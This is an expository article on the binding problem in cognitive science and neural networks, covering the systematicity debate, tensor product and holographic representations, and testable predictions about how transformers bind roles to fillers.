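# The binding problem in cognitive science and what it predicts about transformer representations

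## What the binding problem is and what a transformer has to solve it with

Binding means representing which features belong together, or which value belongs to which role. The binding problem is how a network that represents features and concepts as patterns of activity does this. The problem arose in models of the brain and of perception, spread to the study of language and reasoning, and now also concerns the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models.

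Suppose a network has to represent a scene with a red square and a blue circle, and it has one vector (a list of numbers) for each of the four features: red is (2, 0, 1), blue is (0, 1, 1), square is (1, 3, 0) and circle is (0, 1, 2). The easiest way to represent the whole scene is to add the four vectors. Here are the sums for this scene and for one with the colours swapped.

| Scene | Square with its colour | Circle with its colour | Total |
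|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (3, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 3) | (3, 5, 4) |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 4, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 5, 4) |

Choosing different vectors would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order or grouping of its terms. Any four vectors give the same total for both scenes. A network can work out from the total that red, blue, a square and a circle are present, but not which colour the square is. The middle columns differ between the scenes, so this information is lost only when both objects are combined into one vector.

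### Feature binding, variable binding and the unity of experience

Several problems are called the binding problem. One is feature binding, the problem of representing which features, such as colour and shape, belong to which object. Yu and Lau (2023) describe it in *The Binding Problem 2.0* as a problem people face when they look at several objects or hold them in working memory.

Variable binding means temporarily assigning a value to a variable or role. In "cats chase dogs", the role of agent, the one who acts, has the value "cats", and in the next sentence the agent may be someone else. A role is a position in a structure of this kind, and the item that occupies it is the filler. Von der Malsburg writes in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* that the term "binding" was first used in logic and rule-based systems and later applied to the perceptual problem. He nonetheless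 treats variable binding as a special case of the wider binding problem.

Feldman's 2013 review of the field separated four problems, which *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* lists as coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding. Unlike the other three, the subjective unity of perception is about experience. It concerns why a person has a single experience of a red square instead of one experience of red and another of a square. Revonsuo points out in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* that some formulations of the binding problem don't mention consciousness, while others are directly about experience. Whether a system gets the colour of the square right depends on what it represents and computes, and an experimenter can test that in a language model without taking a view on whether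 the model experiences anything. This discussion can therefore leave out the unity of consciousness.

### Where the problem came from

An early version of the binding problem appears in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962), which proposes an experiment on a perceptron, a simple neural network that Rosenblatt intended as a model of the brain. The network has four output units. Two code shape, with (1, 0) for a triangle and (0, 1) for a square, and two code position, with (1, 0) for the top half of the field and (0, 1) for the bottom. The experimenter trains the network on one figure at a time and then presents a triangle above a square. Because both shapes and both positions are now present, the network could easily name the shape of one figure and the position of the other.

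Rosenblatt's remedy was to add feedback from the output units to the units before them. If the "triangle" unit happens to become more active than the other shape unit, the feedback strengthens the units that respond to the triangle, and these in turn strengthen "top". He predicted that the network would settle on (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), each of which correctly describes one figure. This solves the pairing problem, but only by ignoring the other figure.

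Two decades later, von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to a single gap, its inability to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. He proposed using the timing of signals to express these relations. In the later review, he reduced Rosenblatt's example to four neurons, for triangle, square, upper field and lower field. A triangle above a square activates all four, so an output neuron that fires when "square" and "upper field" are both active will respond wrongly. Von der Malsburg called this fusing of several objects into one indistinct whole the "superposition catastrophe". The psychologist Anne Treisman found that people make the same sort of error when they have too little time to look.

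Some researchers doubt that the brain has a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the problem may arise only from assuming that separate areas of the visual cortex process colour, shape and motion, so that something has to recombine the results. They point to recordings in which the same neurons respond to several features, and to artificial networks that handle images well without separating the features and rejoining them. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that people do sometimes bind features wrongly. In one display, dots of one colour drift up and dots of another drift down at the centre, and the directions are reversed at the edges. Viewers who look near the centre can see the central pairing of colour and motion across the whole display. Arnold also doubts that artificial networks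 reveal much about human vision, because the two work under different constraints.

Misbinding seems to be strong evidence that some binding takes place. It is weaker evidence for the old picture of wholly separate feature maps, and Arnold grants that the problem may differ from the one earlier researchers had in mind. The caution about artificial networks also applies to experiments on transformers, which can show whether a mechanism is necessary or sufficient for binding in a network, but not which mechanism the brain uses. The dispute also has little bearing on variable binding. Visual features may co-occur in regular ways that a brain can exploit, but cats and dogs chase each other, so no regularity in the world determines which one is chasing the other in a given sentence.

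### One unit for every combination

The simplest remedy is to give every combination its own unit. One unit responds to a red square and another to a blue square, which removes the ambiguity. In language, a unit for each of 1,000 nouns in each of 20 roles makes 20,000 units, which is feasible. Activating "cats as agent" and "dogs as patient" (the one acted upon) together then distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

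Giving each combination of role and noun its own unit stops working when a sentence has two clauses. "Cats chase dogs while owls watch mice" and "cats chase mice while owls watch dogs" activate the same units, those for cats and owls as agents and for dogs and mice as patients. To tell the sentences apart, the network needs units that each represent two role-noun combinations at once. With 20 roles and 1,000 nouns, there are 190 pairs of roles and a million choices of nouns for each pair, which requires 190 million units. A sentence about a giver, a gift and a recipient requires units for three combinations at once. There are 1,140 ways to choose three roles and a billion choices of nouns for each, so this takes 1.14 trillion units, about 13 times the roughly 86 billion neurons in the human brain.

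Having a separate unit for each combination also makes learning harder. A unit for "walrus as recipient" has to acquire its connections from cases in which a walrus receives something, because whatever the network has learned about walruses as agents is stored in a different unit. Von der Malsburg similarly objects that layered networks that develop combination units through training need a long training period, and that the result serves only one context.

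The count in the first half of this argument assumes that each unit stands for exactly one combination. O'Reilly and Busby give a good reply in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, which shows how much changes without that assumption. Their small example has three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each, and displays of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. These six units cannot distinguish a red square and green circle from a red circle and green square. A seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle stays off for the first display and comes on for the second. This one unit separates all nine pairs of displays that the other six confuse.

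They also trained a network to answer questions about where two objects were on a four-by-four grid and how they were placed relative to each other. The network had 200 hidden units (units between input and output) to cover 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of them, it answered roughly 95 per cent of questions correctly for familiar objects in new places. For objects that were not in the training data, errors levelled off near 15 per cent. So the counting argument works against dedicated units but not against every code that mixes features together. It is less clear whether this reply extends to a paragraph of English, which is far more complex than two objects on a small grid, and O'Reilly and Busby themselves thought that the brain would also need selective attention.

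### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, which has thousands of entries in large models. The vector starts out encoding only the token, and then each layer in a stack adds its output to the vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, mention that the residual stream is commonly thought of as a communication channel, where a layer can read what earlier layers wrote and add more.

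Each layer has a part that works on every position separately and a part, attention, that moves information between positions. Attention runs as follows.

1. At each position the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. To update a given position, it takes the query there and compares it with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The comparison is an inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A larger number means a better match.
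3. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only two positions are in play, with scores of 4 and 1, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. With equal scores they are 0.5 each.
4. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the position in question.

A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. By itself, the comparison in the second step does not depend on word order, so designers supply position information separately. Many current models do this by rotating the queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position.

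"Cats" and "dogs" have different tokens and therefore separate vectors, but the binding problem arises when the model has to combine information from them. Suppose the text continues with a question about who does the chasing. The model produces its answer at the last position, and information from the nouns reaches that position only through attention, as a weighted sum. If the two nouns get equal weight and their values encode only "cats" and "dogs", the sum is the same for both sentences, as it was for the coloured shapes. To avoid this, either the weights have to favour the right noun, which requires something in the keys that marks it as the agent, or the values have to include a mark of their own. Position alone would not work as a mark, since the agent comes last in "dogs are chased by cats".

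### Concepts as directions

Much research on the inner workings of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes each concept as a direction in its vector space and represents several concepts by adding their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

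In the general form that Wattenberg and Viégas use, a vector x is a weighted sum

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is a direction of length 1 for some feature and each a is the strength of that feature, usually zero. If the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of x with v₁ comes close to a₁. Suppose that x contains two features at strength 1 and that the inner product of their directions is 0.05. Reading off the first then gives 1.05, which is near enough. Because small errors of this kind do little harm while few features are active, the number of features m can exceed the number of entries in the vector, an arrangement known as superposition.

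The hypothesis has a good deal of support. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis that found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. When the analysts strengthened that component, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The hypothesis works well as an account of how a model represents whether a concept is present or absent.

A plain sum of vectors doesn't show who did what. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become the sum of the vectors for cats, chase and dogs. The same ambiguity arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck and a capybara, where the sum of the two vectors fits either animal perched on the other equally well.

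A defender of the hypothesis can remove the ambiguity by choosing different concepts, so that the directions stand for "cats as subject" and "dogs as object". McCoy and colleagues find this unlikely, because the model would have to learn an independent direction for every word in every position. This is the one-unit-per-combination remedy with directions in place of units. Superposition weakens the objection, since 20,000 directions might well fit into a vector of a few thousand entries. The model would still have to learn them one by one, though, and learning 190 million directions for pairs would be much harder. The more plausible options still add vectors but change each word's vector according to its role, by a rule that applies to all words.

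### Probes and causal interventions

To find out whether a model does anything like this, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a small model, called a probe, to read a given piece of information from those activations. They run the network on many sentences, record the activation vector at some layer and token, and label each vector (say, with the noun that is the agent). Then they fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. A linear probe does little more than take inner products of these vectors with learned directions.

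A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the model uses it. If the agent comes first in every training sentence, a probe for agents may have learned only word order. A probe with enough capacity may also work out the answer from the words itself, even if the network never did.

Researchers can also make a subtler mistake, which Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate with a hypothetical layer. The layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, giving tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, where A is a fixed matrix. Suppose the direction v represents toxic content. After this layer, the concept also appears as Av, which means "the previous word was toxic". If a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, and that token is a harmless function word, the probe will find Av and may predict the model's behaviour well. But if the next word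 depends mainly on v, subtracting Av will not make the output much less toxic. Wattenberg and Viégas present this explanation as speculative, but they cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting behaviour differed from the best one for steering it.

For this reason, causal interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers change a model's internal activations and check whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. One method is to run the model on two sentences, copy a vector from the first run into the second and compare the answers. Another is to calculate an edit from a theory of how the model encodes information. McCoy and colleagues edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped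 the clever lawyer".

Intervention results can also be misleading. An edit may fail to change the answer because the model holds a second copy of the information at another token. Replacing a whole vector carries over everything in it, so a changed answer shows only that the vector contained something relevant. A sharper test changes one thing and predicts a specific wrong answer. If a model marks agents and patients in a particular way, swapping only those two marks in its representation of "cats chase dogs" should make it name the dogs as the chasers, while it still correctly answers that the animals in the sentence are cats and dogs.

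## The argument that neural networks lack structured representations

An experimenter can swap the marks for agent and patient only if the model's representation of the sentence has separable parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that representations in neural networks have no such parts. They were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. They defended the Classical view, on which thinking means operating on symbols in a "language of thought", roughly as a computer operates on expressions in its memory.

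Connectionists and Classical theorists agreed that the mind has states that represent the world, but they disagreed about how these states relate to each other. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a connectionist can say only that one representation excites or inhibits another, while a Classical theorist can also say that one is part of another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn use the example of inferring "A" from "A and B". A network can make this inference if a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both labels contain the letter A, but relabelling the nodes would not change how activity spreads, and the node for "A and B" has no part that represents A. A Classical machine instead writes expressions on a tape and follows a rule that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. Because the rule depends only on the expression's form, it turns "A&B" into "A" and also turns "(A or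 B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)".

A Classical system has to meet two conditions. First, its complex representations must have constituents, which are parts that themselves represent something, and the meaning of the whole must depend on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes must respond to this structure. Spreading a representation over many units does not guarantee that it has constituents, since a pattern over a thousand units may contain no smaller pattern that means anything.

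### From systematic thought to constituents

The argument has four steps.

1. Thought is systematic: whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Representations with constituents explain this, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Representations without constituents leave it unexplained.
4. A network therefore either lacks constituents and fails as a theory of thought, or has them and merely implements a symbol system.

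An older argument was based on productivity, the ability to think or understand an unlimited number of different things. A finite mind can do this if it builds complex representations from a limited stock of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn added a point about memory. Giving a Turing machine (an idealised computer) more tape doesn't change its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore its computation. But connectionists could reject the premise that human abilities are unlimited. Two of them, Rumelhart and McClelland, pointed out that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited resources such as memory, and replied that people have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. They still chose not to rely on productivity, because systematicity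 led to the same conclusion without assuming unlimited abilities.

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Systematicity rules out such gaps, and native speakers don't have them. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a speaker who has mastered the English pattern of noun phrase, verb, noun phrase can say "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and "John loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument from sentences to thoughts, and they were willing to bet that it also holds for animals. They did not expect anyone to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could not learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

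A connectionist could give the network one unit for "John as agent" and another for "John as patient", but this approach takes many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that even a network with room for all of them wouldn't explain why a mind that has one of the John units always has the other, because the two are as unrelated to each other as either is to a unit for "has a handle". Superposition would make room for both features without relating them to each other.

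*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that critics challenged Fodor and Pylyshyn's premises. Some built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others argued that people are less systematic than the two had supposed. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure, so a lack of structure could not be the main difference between the two camps. Fodor went on to contest one of these attempts, Paul Smolensky's, for most of a decade.

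### Whether the parts of a tensor product are really there

Smolensky replied to the challenge in papers of 1987 and 1988 with the tensor product representation, which multiplies each filler vector by its role vector and adds up the products. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends it with the example "Jack loves Jill". A network that has vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and for the roles of subject, verb and object, can build a vector for this sentence and also one for "Jill loves Jack". It can also recover the filler of a given role, an operation called unbinding. But the vector for Jack need not appear in the sentence's vector the way the word "Jack" appears in the written sentence.

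Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) based their argument in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* on this difference. They stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The written word "Jack" meets this condition, but the vector for Jack does not. They argued that constituents that are not actually present cannot affect anything, so no process in the network can be sensitive to them, and the vector at most represents a structure without having one.

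A small example helps to test this claim. Let one number stand for each animal: 2 for cats, 3 for owls and 5 for dogs. Let the role of agent have the vector (1, 1) and the role of patient (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3).

Neither 2 nor 5 appears in the result. But a unit that takes half the sum of the two entries outputs 2, the agent, and a unit that takes half their difference outputs 5, the patient. If owls replace the cats, the vector becomes (8, −2). The agent unit's output rises to 3, and the patient unit's output stays at 5.

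So the agent has its own effect on what happens next, although no single entry of the vector holds it. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the 7 and the −3 are the real causes and that the 2 only describes them. But half the sum of two activities is as physical a property as either activity alone, and if changing it changes the outcome in a regular way, that seems enough to make it a cause.

They have a better objection, which is that a vector has no unique decomposition. The vector (7, −3) can also be written as 7 × (1, 0) − 3 × (0, 1), or as infinitely many other sums. Guarini replies that the wiring of a tensor product network determines which decomposition counts. A Classical machine also needs some way of interpreting spaces, or it might divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". This seems right, but it means that Smolensky's side can't establish that a vector has constituents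 just by finding a neat decomposition. They must also show that later processing uses it. If the next unit received only the entry 7, it would respond to a blend of agent and patient, and the agent would have no effect of its own.

Smolensky's side therefore has the better argument on causal efficacy, though only about what a network can do. In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede still considered it an open question whether processes could be properly sensitive to structure without explicit constituents. David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that did this. Aydede also observed that Fodor and McLaughlin had given little argument that it was impossible, beyond asking how else a process could be sensitive to structure.

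Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that although Smolensky can wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, he could just as well wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. Systematicity would then be an accident of the wiring. Guarini accepts this objection for connectionist networks in general but not for tensor product networks, because they can build bRa whenever they can build aRb.

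Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. A grammar with separate classes of nouns for subjects and objects would still use constituents throughout, but it could allow "John loves the girl" without allowing "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects so differently, but this doesn't follow from children's use of symbols. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which newer architectures trained on perfectly systematic data failed to generalise systematically, so any systematicity in a transformer language model depends on its training as well as its design.

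It is also unclear whether a successful tensor product network would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn or vindicate them. Guarini counts it as non-Classical, because the causal steps it uses to decompose a vector differ from those a symbol machine uses to decompose a sentence. Aydede counts it as a language of thought, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions do not restrict how a system meets them. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encoding Classical trees but still rejected the solution. Part of this disagreement is about the word "Classical". The part that matters for experiments is whether a symbolic description is exactly or only roughly true of the network.

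### Two stars in one sentence

The linguist Ray Jackendoff renewed the challenge in *Foundations of Language* (2002) with four problems for theories of how the brain handles language. One is the number of bindings in even a short sentence, whose sounds, grammar and meaning all have to line up. Another is that rules of grammar hold for any item of a given kind, and so seem to need variables. A third is that people remember a new sentence for moments but an idiom for life, and both kinds of memory have to preserve structure.

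Jackendoff's "problem of 2" arises when one item occurs twice, as in "the little star beside the big star". A network with a single unit for "star" can't switch it on twice. If "little", "big" and "star" are all active, the pattern doesn't distinguish one star from two, and adding the vector for "star" a second time only doubles it. "John loves John" is a milder case because John fills two different roles. A code based on roles can distinguish the two stars only if it gives them different roles, such as "first object" and "second object".

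A transformer has an initial advantage because each occurrence of "star" has its own token position and residual stream. But if a later position must retrieve the size of one star and its query matches only the content "star", it gets an equal blend of little and big. The model therefore needs something besides content to pick out one occurrence.

Separate token positions also change the dispute over constituents. While a transformer processes "cats chase dogs", a vector remains available at the position of "cats", so in one sense the part is present whenever the whole is, much as Fodor and McLaughlin required. Their objection still applies wherever the model represents several things in one vector. For example, the phrase "the little star" has no position of its own, so the model may have to represent it at the last of its three tokens.

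### Three positions on symbols and networks

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) asks how describing a system as units and connections relates to describing it as symbols and rules. Implementationalists hold that the symbolic account is exactly true and that the network implements it as machine code implements a program. Eliminativists hold that the two accounts have no systematic relation and that cognitive science can do without the symbolic one. Smolensky's own position, which he labelled "limitivist", is that the symbolic account is approximately true and that the unit-level account explains when and why.

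He compared this to physics. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false if quantum theory is right, but quantum theory explains why Newton's laws work so well for large, slow bodies, and physicists could not do without them. Similarly, the symbolic account of a network should become more accurate as, for example, the number of units or the strength of the connections grows without bound, or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero.

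For example, when an attention head's scores for two positions differ by 3, the lower-scoring position gets about 5 per cent of the weight. When they differ by 10, it gets less than 0.005 per cent, and the head behaves almost exactly like a pointer in a computer program, which fetches whatever is stored at one address.

Smolensky complained that commentators tended to recognise only the two extremes, with one reading him as an eliminativist and another as a strong implementationalist. Implementation would be less of a defeat for connectionists than the word "merely" suggests. The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, commenting on Smolensky's article, thought a convincing example of a symbol processor emerging from a network would be a great victory for connectionists, because it would show how the processor does its job.

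### The debate after large language models

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the old behavioural evidence no longer supports symbols over neural networks. Psychologists used to infer symbols from people's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do all of this to a comparable degree by the standards researchers apply to people. Even for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67 per cent of generated sentences had a syntactic structure absent from the training data. Language models also have lapses that look far from systematic, such as giving an unsafe response because of a misspelling or a change of capitals. But people have lapses too, and knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

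Griffiths and colleagues propose a resolution based on David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. A theory at the computational level describes the problem a system solves, while one at the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic may correctly describe the problem, while neural networks describe how minds approximate the solution. Griffiths and colleagues add that the successful networks all learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, including language, computer code and mathematics.

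This is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not yet answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They could reply that a network with such abilities must have acquired constituents, so behaviour alone cannot refute them. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbol systems outright, but they expect the truth to lie between implementation and elimination, and they want researchers to study the networks' internal mechanisms.

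### Predictions for a transformer

If a transformer represents who did what with constituents, whether explicit or folded into one vector, three predictions follow.

| Prediction | Experiment | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a representation can be edited separately | Replace cats with owls as the agent in the representation of "cats chase dogs" | The model also changes its answer about who is being chased |
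| The same code serves an item in every role | Estimate the code for owls from sentences with owls as agents, then use it to insert owls as the patient | The edit fails, although the same method works for nouns already seen as patients |
| Two occurrences of an item stay apart | Change the size of one star in "the little star beside the big star" | The size of the other star changes too |

The same code need not mean the same vector, as long as the role changes every noun's vector by the same rule.

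A transformer could conceivably fail these tests and still handle new sentences systematically. That result would refute the third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since something other than constituents would explain systematicity. It would not settle whether people think in symbols.

Eliminativism would be hard to defend if all three predictions held, especially if vectors for roles and fillers estimated from some sentences correctly predicted the effects of edits in others, because an eliminativist would have to dismiss this as coincidence.

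Implementationalism would be hard to defend if the predictions failed, or if they held but the model made errors that a symbol program would not make. Suppose a model often mixes up which animal did what when the animals are owls and hawks, but rarely when they are owls and horses. Defenders could blame limited resources, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did to explain why people struggle with hard sentences. But limited memory explains errors that increase with the number of items better than it explains errors that increase with the items' similarity.

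On Smolensky's view, similarity should cause errors because similar items tend to have overlapping vectors. These errors should become less common as the overlap shrinks and as attention settles on a single position. It would count against this view if a symbolic account held exactly even where vectors overlap heavily, or if errors stayed just as common when the vectors barely overlapped.

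## Binding by multiplying roles and fillers

Smolensky based his expectation that similar items cause errors on the tensor product representation, a code that *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) sets out in full. The earlier example, with a single number for each animal, used a very small version of this code. When the animals have vectors too, the code combines each animal (the filler) with its role by taking the outer product, which multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector.

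To represent "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb:

1. Divide the sentence into roles and fillers. Cats fill the role of agent and dogs the role of patient.
2. Choose a vector for each. Let cat be (1, 2), dog (3, 1), agent (1, 0) and patient (0, 1).
3. Take the outer product of each filler with its role. The result is a matrix, a grid with a row for each entry of the filler and a column for each entry of the role.
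4. Add the matrices.

The table gives the results for this sentence and its reverse, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Agent part | Patient part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1 0; 2 0] | [0 3; 0 1] | [1 3; 2 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | [3 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 2] | [3 1; 1 2] |

Unlike a plain sum of the animals' vectors, the final matrix differs between the two sentences.

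To find the agent, multiply the matrix by the agent vector, which means taking the inner product of each row with (1, 0). For "cats chase dogs" the first row gives 1 and the second gives 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cat. In symbols, if M is the sum of the products f₁ ⊗ r₁ and f₂ ⊗ r₂, then

M r₁ = f₁ (r₁ · r₁) + f₂ (r₂ · r₁).

The first inner product is 1 and the second is 0, so only f₁ remains. An attention head without its softmax would do the same, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Unbinding also works in the other direction, from a filler to its role. If one item fills two roles, as in "John loves John", unbinding gives the sum of both role vectors.

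A network can build the matrix with one unit per cell, where each unit multiplies one filler unit's activity by one role unit's. These units resemble the dedicated units for combinations, but each stands for a pair of vector entries instead of a noun in a role. If noun vectors have 50 entries and role vectors have 20, the network needs 1,000 of these units, and it can add new nouns without adding units.

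### Crosstalk and how to remove it

With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the matrix holds the agent and the second holds the patient. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the tensor product then reduces to a set of slots. Smolensky was more interested in roles that are spread over many units and may overlap.

Suppose the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" becomes [2.8 2.4; 2.6 0.8], and unbinding it with the agent vector gives

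(2.8, 2.6) = (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1).

This is cat plus 0.6 dog, where 0.6 is the inner product of the two role vectors. A network that chose the animal with the nearest vector would wrongly answer "dog", because (2.8, 2.6) is about 1.6 from dog and 1.9 from cat.

To remove this crosstalk, the network can unbind with a different vector, one whose inner product with agent is 1 and with patient is 0. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying the matrix by it gives

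(2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4, 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = (1, 2),

which is exactly cat. For the patient, the vector (0, 1.25) returns exactly (3, 1). These are the dual vectors of the roles. They are the rows of the inverse of the matrix that has the role vectors as its columns, and Smolensky describes a simple network that could learn them.

Dual vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two entries therefore can't support exact unbinding for three roles. The duals also get longer as the roles get closer together. If patient were (0.96, 0.28), the dual for agent would be about (1, −3.43), almost three times as long as before, and it would magnify any noise in the matrix in proportion.

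When there are more roles than entries in each role vector, some crosstalk is unavoidable, but it may be small. Smolensky calculated its size for role vectors that have N entries and point in random directions. On average, reading out one role also retrieves about 8 per cent of another role's filler if N is 100, and 0.8 per cent if N is 10,000. If all these intrusions reinforced one another, together they would be as large as the correct filler at about 13 role-filler pairs for N = 100 and 126 for N = 10,000. On this estimate, capacity grows with the square root of N.

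Smolensky called the estimate very conservative because intrusions can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. If their signs are random, the total error grows with the square root of the number of pairs, and it takes roughly N pairs for the error to become as large as the correct filler. In either case, each new pair makes all the others a little harder to recover, and there is no definite point at which the code is full. Smolensky called this "graceful saturation".

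### Roles inside roles

The mathematics does not determine the roles, and a bad choice brings the binding problem back. Smolensky's example is a network that has to represent the strings "ab" and "cd" at once. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the sum is the same as for "ad" and "cb". The same happens with "cats chase dogs while owls watch mice" if both clauses use the plain roles of agent and patient.

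One remedy is to use more specific roles, such as "agent of chasing". This role can be a product too, so that the code for the cats is cat ⊗ (chase ⊗ agent). If each of the three vectors has two entries, the result has eight numbers, one for every way of choosing an entry from each vector. Two clauses about chasing would still need something else to distinguish them, such as a role for each clause.

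A filler can itself be a structure. In "owls know that cats chase dogs", the filler for what the owls know is a whole clause, which is already represented by a matrix. Multiplying that matrix by a role vector gives a three-dimensional array, and embedding the whole sentence in another clause would add a fourth dimension. Smolensky proved that if the roles are linearly independent, a fixed linear operation can extract the left or right half of any binary tree, whatever the tree contains. A network could therefore use the same weights to take apart sentences it had never processed.

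The representation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If every vector has d entries, binding a filler to k nested roles takes d^(k+1) numbers. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the psychologist Gary Marcus that five levels of embedding would require about ten million nodes, which he considered "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) gives a larger example, in which a tensor of order five built from 128-entry vectors has 128⁵, or about 34 billion, entries.

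### Codes that stay the same size

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2019) define them by the fact that every operation keeps vectors the same length. A bound pair is as long as its filler, so it can serve as a filler in the next binding without making the code larger.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations bind by circular convolution. If the entries of f and r are numbered from 0 to d − 1, entry k of the result is

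zₖ = f₀rₖ + f₁rₖ₋₁ + f₂rₖ₋₂ + …

with one term for each entry of f. The numbering of r wraps around, so that r₋₁ is its last entry. For vectors with two entries this means z₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₁ and z₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀. With the original roles, cat as agent becomes (1, 2) and dog as patient becomes (1, 3), so "cats chase dogs" is (2, 5). "Dogs chase cats" is (5, 2).

The same numbers come from the tensor product. In the matrix [1 3; 2 1], the top left and bottom right cells add up to 2, and the other two add up to 5. Circular convolution is therefore a linear transformation of the tensor product that adds cells together and keeps only the totals. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) defines a family of codes between the two, which add together fewer and fewer cells until all are kept separate, as in the full tensor product.

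Merging cells loses information. The matrix [2 5; 0 0] also gives (2, 5), so the totals alone cannot determine the original matrix. To unbind a role, Plate convolves the total with a rearranged copy of the role vector, which keeps the first entry and reverses the order of the rest. Rearranging the agent vector (1, 0) leaves it unchanged, and convolving the total with it gives (2, 5), which is the vector for cat plus (1, 3). The unwanted (1, 3) is the vector for dog with its entries swapped. With long random vectors, the unwanted part looks like noise and does not resemble the vector for any particular word.

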